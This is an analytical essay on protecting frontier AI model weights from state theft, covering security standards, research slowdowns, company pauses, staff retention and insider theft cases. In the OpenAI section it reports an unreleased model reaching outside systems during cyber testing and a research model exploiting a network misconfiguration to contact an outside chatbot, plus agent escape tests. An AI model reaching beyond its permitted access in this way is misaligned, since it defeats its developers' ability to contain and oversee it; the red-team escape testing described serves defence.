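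The rate could rise because a state's best chances may come after the second year, once it has had time to place a spy or compromise a supplier. AI models are also getting better at hacking, and the state may assign more people as the weights become more valuable. Flaws it has already found may remain useful for a long time. RAND cites a 2017 study in which the median time before an outsider discovered the same unknown flaw was five years.

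The rate could also fall as the company repairs weaknesses and its staff gain experience. Even if nothing changes, a company that has survived two years of serious attacks has some reason to think its defenses are among the better ones. In an extreme case, the system might have a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw that the state will find within two years, and an 80% chance of containing none. The chance of holding out for five years would then be 80%, the same as for two years. Real systems are unlikely to be so stable, because companies keep adding chips, software and staff, any of which can introduce a new weakness.

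The figures also assume a single attacker. If two states made separate top-priority attempts at a constant rate, the chance that both failed over five years would be only 33 to 59%.

### Can anyone protect a file in daily use?

Another commenter in the same exchange, who had worked in formal security, thought it unreasonable to expect a company to protect a file for even two years while using it. They had first taken "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's most important goals, but they held the same view after learning that it meant one of the year's top three cyberattacks.

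The commenter said RAND had left out many standard spying techniques, but didn't name them. They also thought no company would accept the isolation and supply chain rules, because security that strict would practically shut the company down. In their experience, organizations refuse the measure they need, adopt a much weaker one and treat the two as equivalent. They saw a sign of this in RAND's list, which calls for a "completely isolated network" but also for strict limits on its external connections.

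The warning about weak substitutes is persuasive. Anthropic narrowed its own security standard in May 2025, which is some evidence for the warning. A company could announce SL5 while making exceptions that a state would find.

It is less clear that SL5 would fail if a company really adopted it. The commenter cited experience but gave no numbers, and the 80 to 90% figure is no better supported. Confidential computing is meant to protect a file while it is in use, although the chips aren't good enough yet. Nobody has run a frontier model under full SL5 protection against a real top-priority attack, so the best available evidence is how well other closely guarded secrets have been kept.

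### Secrets that states stole and secrets they didn't

One of the failures involved the designs of the F-35, an American fighter jet. Ladish says the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and that China stole many of the plans and used them to build a similar fighter. The thieves broke into some of the less secure companies working on the jet and used that access to reach others. Frontier model weights are at similar risk when several cloud providers hold copies.

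Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the American government's personnel agency. The records included answers to the SF-86, which asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, information that could help a spy recruit or blackmail someone. According to Ladish, the theft also exposed CIA officers posing as diplomats, because their names were missing from the database. An AI company that collected similar forms under the SL5 draft would have to protect them too.

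Neither theft tests SL5, because the hackers came in through connected networks. But spy agencies with far stricter security have lost secrets too. RAND notes that a Chinese group had an NSA hacking tool at least four years before anyone discovered this, and that a 2017 leak exposed the CIA's tools for breaking into phones and computers. These files were small, and an agency risks revealing a hacking tool each time it uses one on a target.

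Root cryptographic keys have a better record. A root key is a secret number at the top of a chain of digital signatures, which computers use to check that websites and software are genuine. Owners usually keep root keys offline in hardware security modules, devices built to sign with a key but never release it. Nevo told AI Frontiers that after decades of trial and error, people know a key can sign or decrypt 100 million times without leaking. Keys in everyday use are more exposed. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts, including American officials' accounts.

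Model weights are more like nuclear weapon designs than nuclear weapons, because a spy can copy them and leave the original in place. During the Second World War, staff at Los Alamos lived on a closed site, and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. The physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. There is no public record of a state stealing another state's nuclear weapon, but a warhead is heavy and under armed guard, its owner would notice if it disappeared, and nobody needs to use it every day.

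Weights that serve millions of users are now most like the personnel records, since both are digital files in constant use on connected computers. But unlike the government staff, who had to read the records to use them, a chatbot's users never need to read its weights. In principle, a company could protect weights as it protects a key, inside hardware that uses them but never releases them. RAND recommended developing such devices for AI.

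Protecting a frontier model would be much harder than protecting a key, which fits in a small device that does a few simple things. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, with complicated software that engineers keep changing. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A model that a company runs in one enclave for its own research would be easier to protect, more like a root key, because far fewer people and machines would need to reach it.

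## How much would tighter security slow research?

Security measures slow research mostly by making people wait for a colleague's approval, missing software or a free computer. Most of the figures people cite for the slowdown are guesses or come from forecasting models.

How much a security measure slows research depends on how much of the work it affects and how much longer that work takes. If a share f of the work takes k times as long as before and the rest is unchanged, research speed falls to 1 / (1 + f(k − 1)) of what it was. A rule that triples the time for 5% of the work slows research by about 9%, while one that triples the time for half of the work slows it by 50%. The formula assumes that people do tasks one after another. A delay slows research less if people can fill it with other work, and more if it holds up a whole team.

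### How each measure takes up time

When a company lets fewer people access the weights, everyone else has to ask one of them to do any job that requires access. The delay depends on how busy those people are. In a standard model of a queue for one person, the average wait is ρ / (1 − ρ) times the length of an average job, where ρ is the share of time that person is busy. The wait is as long as one job when the person is busy 50% of the time, and as long as nine jobs at 90%. A company can avoid much of the delay by giving access to a few more engineers than it seems to need, though this also adds to the number of people who could steal the weights.

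Most staff can do their work through software that returns only the model's outputs. Some need more access, such as engineers who make the model run faster and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside it. In a proposal for securing AI research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish write that interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. These researchers could work inside the protected data center but would have to follow its rules.

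Compartments divide staff into groups that may not discuss their work with other groups. Suppose a company splits 200 researchers into ten groups of 20. Only 1,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs of colleagues can still discuss their work freely. Most of the other pairs would rarely have spoken, so the company loses much less than 90% of its useful conversations. But a team may spend weeks on a fault that another team has already fixed. The loss is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the suggestions that colleagues never made. Compartments mainly protect know-how, so a company that only wants to protect its weights can do without most of them.

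Researchers also use the internet to look things up and to download packages, which are bundles of code written by other programmers. On an isolated network, someone has to bring in and check each package and any others it depends on. A company can do this ahead of time for common packages, but researchers who try new methods will still need unusual ones and will have to wait for them. They also lose web search, though a frontier company can run its own AI model inside the network to answer many of the same questions.

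Reviewing code before it runs can be much more disruptive. Researchers often change a few lines, run the program, look at the result and try again. Someone who does this 20 times a day would spend ten hours waiting if each review took half an hour. Under a strict version of the rule, a randomly chosen colleague inspects every command before anyone works directly with the weights, which takes up the colleague's time too. Review is far less disruptive if the rule covers only the code that touches the weights.

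Confidential computing gives chips the extra work of encrypting or decrypting data as it enters or leaves. Jobs that move a lot of data between chips, such as training, should therefore slow down more than jobs that stay mostly on one chip. A company can make up for this by buying more chips, about 5% more if each chip lost 5% of its speed. Allowing only approved sequences of operations could be a bigger problem, because inventing new operations is part of the research.

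### Cheap measures and expensive ones

| Measure | Cost at the start | Lasting cost | Likely size of the lasting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware login keys, locked-down laptops | Buying and setting up equipment | A few minutes a day | Low |
| Approval by several people for each copy of the weights | Little | Waiting for approval | Low, because full copies are rare |
| Software for using weights without copying them | Building it and moving work onto it | Waiting for new features | Low for most staff, high for a few |
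| Confidential computing | New chips, rewritten software | Slower chips, fewer permitted operations | Unclear |
| Isolated network | Bringing in code and data | Waiting for anything new | Medium to high |
| Compartments | Reorganizing teams | Duplicated work, less help from colleagues | High for research that depends on shared ideas |
| Review of all code before it runs | Little | Waiting for every run | Very high |

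The sizes in the last column are judgments based on how the measures work, not measurements.

For outside auditors, who check a model for dangers, Volkov and colleagues favor two of the cheaper measures. One is a laptop that can't connect to an external drive and whose operating system does little more than connect to the company's research computers. The other is a secure room, like those used for classified intelligence, where auditors can work freely with the model. Volkov and colleagues believe such rooms could easily be cost-effective in cities with many AI researchers, but have not worked out the cost. They also ask how much working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity ("By 20%? By a factor of 2? Factor of 10?") and leave the question for later research.

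Over a few years, a small lasting slowdown can delay research more than a long one-off halt. A six-week halt to all research delays it by 42 days. A lasting slowdown of 5% delays it by 18 days a year and overtakes the halt after about two years and four months. At 10%, it does so after 14 months. A company should therefore be willing to spend a lot of time at the start on good software if this removes a small delay from everyone's working day.

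Introducing a security measure in a hurry increases the initial disruption to research. A company that does so during a crisis has to stop work it could otherwise have moved to the new system gradually, and staff have to learn new tools while the old ones are switched off.

### Brundage's case for protecting only the weights

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, presents both sides of the argument over cost in his essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He defines a "security doomer" as someone who thinks nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers this view reasonable but rejects it.

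Brundage thinks lost time matters more than direct spending on staff and equipment. Employees already get annoyed at having to use a company phone or two-factor login, and a ban on electronics in the office would bother them more. He also expects restricting access and compartmentalizing information to slow research.

A company has limited reason to accept slower research for the sake of security. A serious theft could ruin its reputation and slow it down later, but the public might never find out. The theft could then harm customers and national security without directly harming the company.

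Competition also makes companies reluctant to adopt security measures that slow them down. When Brundage wrote, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI model. He wrote that a company would find a security measure "simply untenable" if it slowed research or product development by, say, 50%, or drove researchers to a competitor. The 50% is hypothetical. Brundage says that most measures have a much smaller effect, but that adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, and he did not expect this to be enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the very powerful systems he thought would soon exist.

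Some traditional security methods could do even more harm. AI researchers need to talk to each other and have easy access to each other's work, whereas staff who maintain nuclear weapons work on a well-defined system that is decades old. Brundage calls the cost of extreme rules "potentially infinite" because they could eliminate the advantage the company wanted to protect.

His answer is to protect less. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to guard than know-how, so he would not try to protect most algorithmic insights. He would also leave many models under ordinary security and apply tighter security only to the weights of the most important ones. He writes that "almost all uses of AI", including those by the companies' own researchers, do not require direct access to the weights.

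In the system he imagines, staff can query a model and train it further through a controlled connection but cannot take the file containing its weights. He would add familiar defenses, such as controls on the data passing through the cables, a requirement that several people approve each transfer of weights, and repeated test break-ins. The company can set stricter rules for more sensitive models and accept more inconvenience.

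Brundage points to nuclear weapons as evidence that people can keep something both secure and ready for use, though doing so has taken billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years. He also expects the burden of security to shrink with practice. Single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once to use many programs, made work safer and easier. Public, well-tested software for safe access to weights could likewise save each company from inventing its own.

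This is a good answer to the 50% figure. If only 5% of research needs direct access to the weights, even tripling the time it takes would reduce output by only about 9%. But Brundage doesn't estimate that share, and it may be higher for the work that matters most, such as designing the next model. A state can also attack in ways that controlled access for staff doesn't prevent, so a company might still need an isolated network, which slows down almost everyone.

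*Implications of the AI security gap*, a more pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that many people in AI strongly underestimate how much strict security would slow research, and that it may slow safety research more than work to make models more capable. The second claim is plausible for interpretability researchers and outside auditors, who often need deeper access to models than customers do. But a company can decide whose work to protect from delays.

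Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rated both companies below SL3, says better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less staff access to sensitive information. Mehta, who reports this, adds that such measures could slow AI model development, but gives no figure and does not quote Rosen on the slowdown.

### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest evidence that tighter security slows research comes from OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing in the summer of 2026. In response, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately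 before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the result of tighter security as "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and receives scores) on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its upcoming model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which shows that safety research need not bear the largest delay.

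A second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a network misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, says it covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its isolated systems, and the agents found vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

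Since October 1, OpenAI's frontier models have practiced web searches on stored pages instead of the live internet during reinforcement learning. Collecting the pages is mostly a one-time task, although the company will have to refresh them. This restriction applies to models in training, and Radar Digital notes that the data centers keep some connections for running and monitoring experiments. The change is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if researchers had to work without the internet.

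Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. If all research had stopped during the pauses and then resumed at full speed, OpenAI would have lost 7% of that year's research. The real loss could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because some work stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI has not said how much the pauses delayed its next model.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored all its work would have to do about 17% less of it (1 − 1/1.2). If only half of the work needed monitoring, the reduction would be about 9%. Research would probably slow by less than these figures, since it also depends on ideas and staff time.

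OpenAI adopted these measures mainly to contain its own models. The measures overlap with defenses against thieves, since isolated networks make it harder to remove weights and the monitors also look for data theft. But a company guarding only against human thieves might not need to inspect every action its models take.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is more directly about weights. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main reasons were to improve the security of the next model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely. StanislavKrym (2026)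 quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had set Anthropic back much, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause.

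Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also estimates a small cost. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that other research and development continues. Staff can use the six weeks to improve methods and run smaller experiments, so training of the next model may start later but go better.

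The same forecasters predict a larger effect from a shorter delay that recurs. Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait.

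The wait shows why lasting slowdowns from security deserve more attention than one-off ones, though it does not defend against theft. Both sets of results come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence in either.

### Which estimates rest on measurement?

| Figure | What it refers to | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A slowdown no company could accept | Brundage | Hypothetical example |
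| 20%, a factor of 2 or a factor of 10 | Lost productivity in a secure room | Volkov and colleagues | Open question |
| A third of a company's budget | The expense of SL5 | Ladish | Guess |
| Roughly 20% extra computing | Monitoring AI models | OpenAI | Company's estimate for its own system |
| Two weeks | First pause in some training | OpenAI | Calendar time |
| 11 days | Second pause | Radar Digital | Calendar time |
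| At least six weeks | Delay to one pretraining run | StanislavKrym, quoting Amodei | Planned calendar time |
| 2–3 days | Effect of that delay on dangerous capabilities | Lifland | Forecasting model |
| 37 days | Effect of a repeated 14-day wait on superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | Forecasting model |

None of these figures compares how much researchers achieved before and after a security change. OpenAI's 20% comes closest to a measurement, but it describes computing power, not research speed. The lengths of the pauses are only calendar time, and the gap between six weeks and two to three days shows that calendar time may be a poor guide to lost progress.

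Companies could collect better evidence than the figures above. They already know how long staff wait for approvals and how many experiments each team runs, and they could introduce a security measure in some teams before others and compare the results. This would still miss some effects, such as ideas that never spread between compartmentalized teams.

### How much slowdown is worth accepting?

A simple example shows how large a slowdown a company could accept. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival and, without a lockdown, has a 2% chance each month of a theft that erases its lead. The chance of no theft in 12 months is 0.98¹², or about 78%. Its expected lead at that point (the average over all possible outcomes) is 6 × 0.78, or about 4.7 months.

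Suppose a lockdown prevents theft completely but slows research by a fraction c. Over 12 months the company loses 12c months of progress, so its lead shrinks to 6 − 12c months. This is better than 4.7 months only if c is less than about 11%. With a 20% slowdown, the company would end the year 3.6 months ahead. With Brundage's hypothetical 50% slowdown, it would lose its whole lead, as it would in a theft.

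Over T months, the lockdown breaks even when the slowdown c equals L(1 − (1 − h)ᵀ) / T, where L is the company's lead in months and h is the monthly risk of theft. As a rough guide, the company can accept a slowdown of slightly less than L × h. The table shows the break-even slowdown over 12 months.

| Lead at the start | 0.5% risk a month | 1% risk a month | 2% risk a month | 5% risk a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
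| 3 months | 1.5% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 11% |
| 6 months | 2.9% | 5.7% | 11% | 23% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 11% | 22% | 46% |

The answer therefore depends heavily on the theft risk, which nobody knows. The lead is somewhat easier to estimate. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which fits the lower two rows. A company can accept much less slowdown when its competitor is an American company a few months behind.

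The example also makes several assumptions that favor the lockdown. No real lockdown is perfect. If one cut the monthly risk of theft from 2% to 0.5%, leaving about an 89% chance of avoiding theft for two years, the break-even slowdown would fall from 11% to about 8%. A theft might also erase only part of the lead, because the thief may lack the chips or know-how to make full use of the model. If a theft erased half the lead, the break-even slowdown for a perfect lockdown would be about 5%. Extending the period to two years would lower the original 11% only to just under 10%.

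The example counts only the company's lead and leaves out misuse. Someone who steals a model could use it to attack computer networks or help build weapons, so a government, or a company that cares about this harm, should accept a larger slowdown than the table implies.

The same calculation applies to one-off delays. If a complete halt to research gave perfect protection for the following year, a halt of up to about 39 days would be worthwhile for the company in the example. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks (42 days) would have been slightly too long if it had stopped all research. If the delay reduced Anthropic's lead by only two to three days, lowering the year's theft risk by just one or two percentage points from the original 22% would be enough to justify it.

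### When AI agents do the research

Some security measures should slow research less as AI agents do more of it. Agents can work inside an isolated data center without phones, travel or a desk outside it, and they can write a replacement for a missing package instead of waiting for someone to bring it in. They can also review code much faster than people can. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so the engineers who now move research onto secure systems might have less to do.

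Companies will also bear part of this expense whether or not anyone tries to steal their weights. A company that must isolate and monitor capable agents to keep them under control already has some of the protection its weights need, so guarding against theft adds less expense than it would for a company starting with an open network.

But waiting for human approval will slow research proportionally more as AI does tasks faster. If a researcher needs ten hours for a task and then waits an hour for approval, the wait reduces output by about 9%. If an agent does the same task in one hour and also waits an hour, its output falls by half. A pause also stops more research when AI does most of the work, because it involves turning off the models.

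The slowdown will therefore depend on how often a person has to approve something. People could set the goals and approve rare steps, such as moving the weights, while AI models checked the routine work. That would remove most of the waiting, but an attacker who manipulated the checking model could get harmful code through without any person seeing it.

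## Would skilled researchers leave a locked-down company?

Strict security could drive away the researchers who make a company's models valuable. A researcher who can't publish, needs permission to talk to colleagues and spends hours waiting for approvals may prefer a nearby rival that pays as much. Government-style clearances could also shut out many of the foreign citizens American AI companies rely on. There is no public evidence that security rules have caused a wave of departures, but no leading company is known to have tried anything as strict as SL5.

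### How often researchers change companies

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The table compares Zeki's figures for hires per departure with two-year retention, the share of recent hires who stayed. The retention figures come from a 2025 study by the investment firm SignalFire, covered by Fortune (2025).

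| Company | Hires per departure | Two-year retention | Known restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% | Staff vetting, access controls, monitoring for insider threats |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% | Review and delay of some research papers |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% | Limits on who may discuss certain projects |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% | A lab building closed to other staff |

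Hires per departure partly reflect how fast a company is growing. If a company hires r people for each one who leaves, and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then the fraction of its starting staff who leave is g / (r − 1). According to Nolan, research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Together with the 2025 ratios of hires to departures, these growth rates suggest that about 7% of Anthropic's starting staff and 21% of OpenAI's left in a year. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages over several years.

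Most of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists pay and company stock as reasons to move, along with computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach. Strict security mainly threatens the last of these.

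The benefit of better security could outweigh a modest rise in departures. If a lockdown made an extra 5% of researchers leave each year, and each took six months to replace, the company would lose about 2.5% of its research time. The company in the earlier example, with a six-month lead and a 2% monthly risk of theft, could accept a slowdown of up to 11%. But the loss would be much larger if those who left included the few people leading the most important work.

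### What happened when companies tightened access

While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes these "information tenting" rules and quotes a person familiar with them: "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the approach. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says the company tightened security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, with changes that included stricter staff vetting.

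City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. None of these accounts mentions anyone quitting over it. OpenAI hired far more people than it lost in 2025, and Constantin reports that its offices still had "tented spaces" and turnstiles in November 2026. Some people may have left over the rules without saying so, but too few to stop OpenAI's growth.

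Anthropic has the best retention figures of the four companies, although it told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. A company can evidently keep researchers under this kind of security, at least if it is growing fast and employees expect their stock to become valuable. Meta is a less encouraging case. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff can't enter, and several of its prized recruits left quickly, though Axios does not link their departures to security.

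The strongest evidence that secrecy drives researchers away comes from DeepMind, though it concerns limits on publication, not on access to weights. DeepMind made about 12 hires for every departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had toughened its reviews of research papers and placed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the drop in the ratio coincided with these rules.

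But current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and stock in companies that had not yet gone public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Most of those who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep secrets, so they probably didn't leave mainly because they wanted openness. A company that wants to protect only its weights can still let its researchers publish.

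The closest public example of a researcher leaving over security involves a company's statements rather than its rules. The Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025). A company can therefore lose researchers over what it says about security, even if its rules don't affect their work.

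### Clearances and foreign-born staff

AI companies don't publish the share of their researchers who were born abroad. The most common substitute is a finding from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure describes academics more than company staff. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which appears to be the original study, about 74% of the top researchers had held university positions while publishing over the previous decade.

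Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, provide better evidence about the people companies hire. They followed 1,757 graduates of top American doctoral programs in AI. Over half were immigrants, judging by where they earned their first degree, and almost 30% came from low- and middle-income Asian countries, mainly India and China. The immigrants were more likely than American graduates to join a top AI company. Fry and Glennon also note that the 11 leading scientists Meta hired for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants. More than half of the researchers at the leading labs are therefore probably foreign-born.

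A clearance requirement would exclude fewer people than this, because many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens. Noncitizens normally can't hold a U.S. security clearance, but naturalized citizens can. Checking someone who has lived and worked abroad may be slow, though. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that investigators might be unable to complete one for many of the people a national AI project would want to hire.

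In June 2026 Anthropic briefly had to exclude its own foreign staff from two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a government letter of June 12 required a license before any "foreign person" could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. In export law this term generally excludes green card holders, but it covered other foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for its customers worldwide.

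A second letter, on June 26, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 but not from those on Fable 5, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The restriction was probably too short to show whether staff would have left over it, but it did show that the government could suddenly stop part of a company's workforce from using the company's best models. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea after companies objected.

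Just Security proposes matching the checks to each person's access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The strictest investigation would apply only to the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This would let a company keep nearly all of its foreign researchers, though with some delays. If a job involves export-controlled technology, the company may need a separate license for each foreign employee, who must stay away from that work while the application is pending.

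California law makes the checks harder. An employer that pays an outside investigator for a report on an applicant must disclose the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want a suspected spy to see what they found. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation.

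Broader exclusion would risk sending talent to competitors abroad, as Simon (2026) argues in a policy brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank. So far, leading Chinese researchers in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a group of them after six years and found that the vast majority, 87, were still at American institutions, including 41 at companies. But it also found that China has become more attractive to researchers because they can work on frontier models there. Researchers who stayed while they could do frontier research in America might leave if a rule ended that work.

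### What scientists accepted at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known test of whether scientists will work under strict secrecy. AI Frontiers describes a town that did not appear on maps, where families arrived under code names and children went to school behind fences. Staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles.

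General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Many physicists objected that they couldn't solve problems without hearing about related work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, set up a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the laboratory's main problems, and Groves put up with it. The scientists also resisted a plan to make them army officers, and the army dropped it. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules.

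Most of the others stayed. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first, they were working with many of the best physicists in the world, and no rival laboratory was offering them more money. Many technicians were soldiers and couldn't resign. People could also lose their reason to stay. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb.

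The secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which received information about the bomb from the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the army machinist David Greenglass. The discussions that helped the scientists also let Fuchs learn about work beyond his own. Limiting those discussions further might have reduced what he could give away, but it would probably have delayed the bomb.

An AI company could not count on the same loyalty in peacetime. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that if top engineers had to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". This is a good argument against copying all of Los Alamos, but SL5 doesn't require staff to live on site, and its strictest rules would cover only small groups. But Nevo conceded that most people wouldn't be happy about such isolation. A company could copy Oppenheimer's compromise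 by guarding the weights tightly and letting researchers talk freely inside the building.

### What could keep people at a strict company

Few employers can offer a researcher enough chips to test ideas on the largest models. Startups may have looser rules, but they struggle to keep people. Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded startup, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios. One of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves future AI. For at least some researchers, OpenAI's attractions evidently outweigh its restrictions.

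Money also helps keep researchers, but rivals can match it. Shares in a company that may soon go public give employees a reason to join and stay until it does, and Nolan found that this had drawn people from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic can no longer offer that prospect, because its shares began trading in November 2026. Some employees may find it easier to leave once they can sell their stock. Axios reports that Amodei has worried about recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. Such recruits might be quicker to leave if the security rules became irritating.

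Some employees want stronger security. For example, senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft standard. But security is their job, so this is little evidence of what researchers think. People who believe their model could be dangerous in the wrong hands have a reason to accept inconvenience if they think the rules are useful. They may be less patient with a rule that mainly protects the company from embarrassment.

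Whether researchers would leave also depends on competitors' security rules. If every leading American lab had to follow the same rules, a researcher couldn't escape them by moving to another. Universities, small startups and foreign companies would still be options, but most have much less computing power.

### What people take with them when they leave

Employees can also take secrets to their next job, which is a reason to tighten security even if some of them dislike it. In the best-documented case, a software engineer named Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of confidential material from Google. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, covering Google's specialized chips and the supercomputers that train its models. Ding began looking for work in China in May 2022,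 while still at Google, and founded an AI company there that year.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that prosecutors had proved the theft, but not that Ding intended it to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

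On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Ding was disorganized and still took thousands of pages from Google, so a careful thief might have taken more. But he took documents, and terabytes of weights would have been much harder to remove.

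Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025, in a case involving a possible move to OpenAI, an American rival. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of its stock and later admitted in writing that he had taken secrets. A judge issued a restraining order in September. Li denies wrongdoing. The lawsuit and an FBI investigation were still open in June 2026, according to Heise's *AI secrets*, and OpenAI says Li never worked there.

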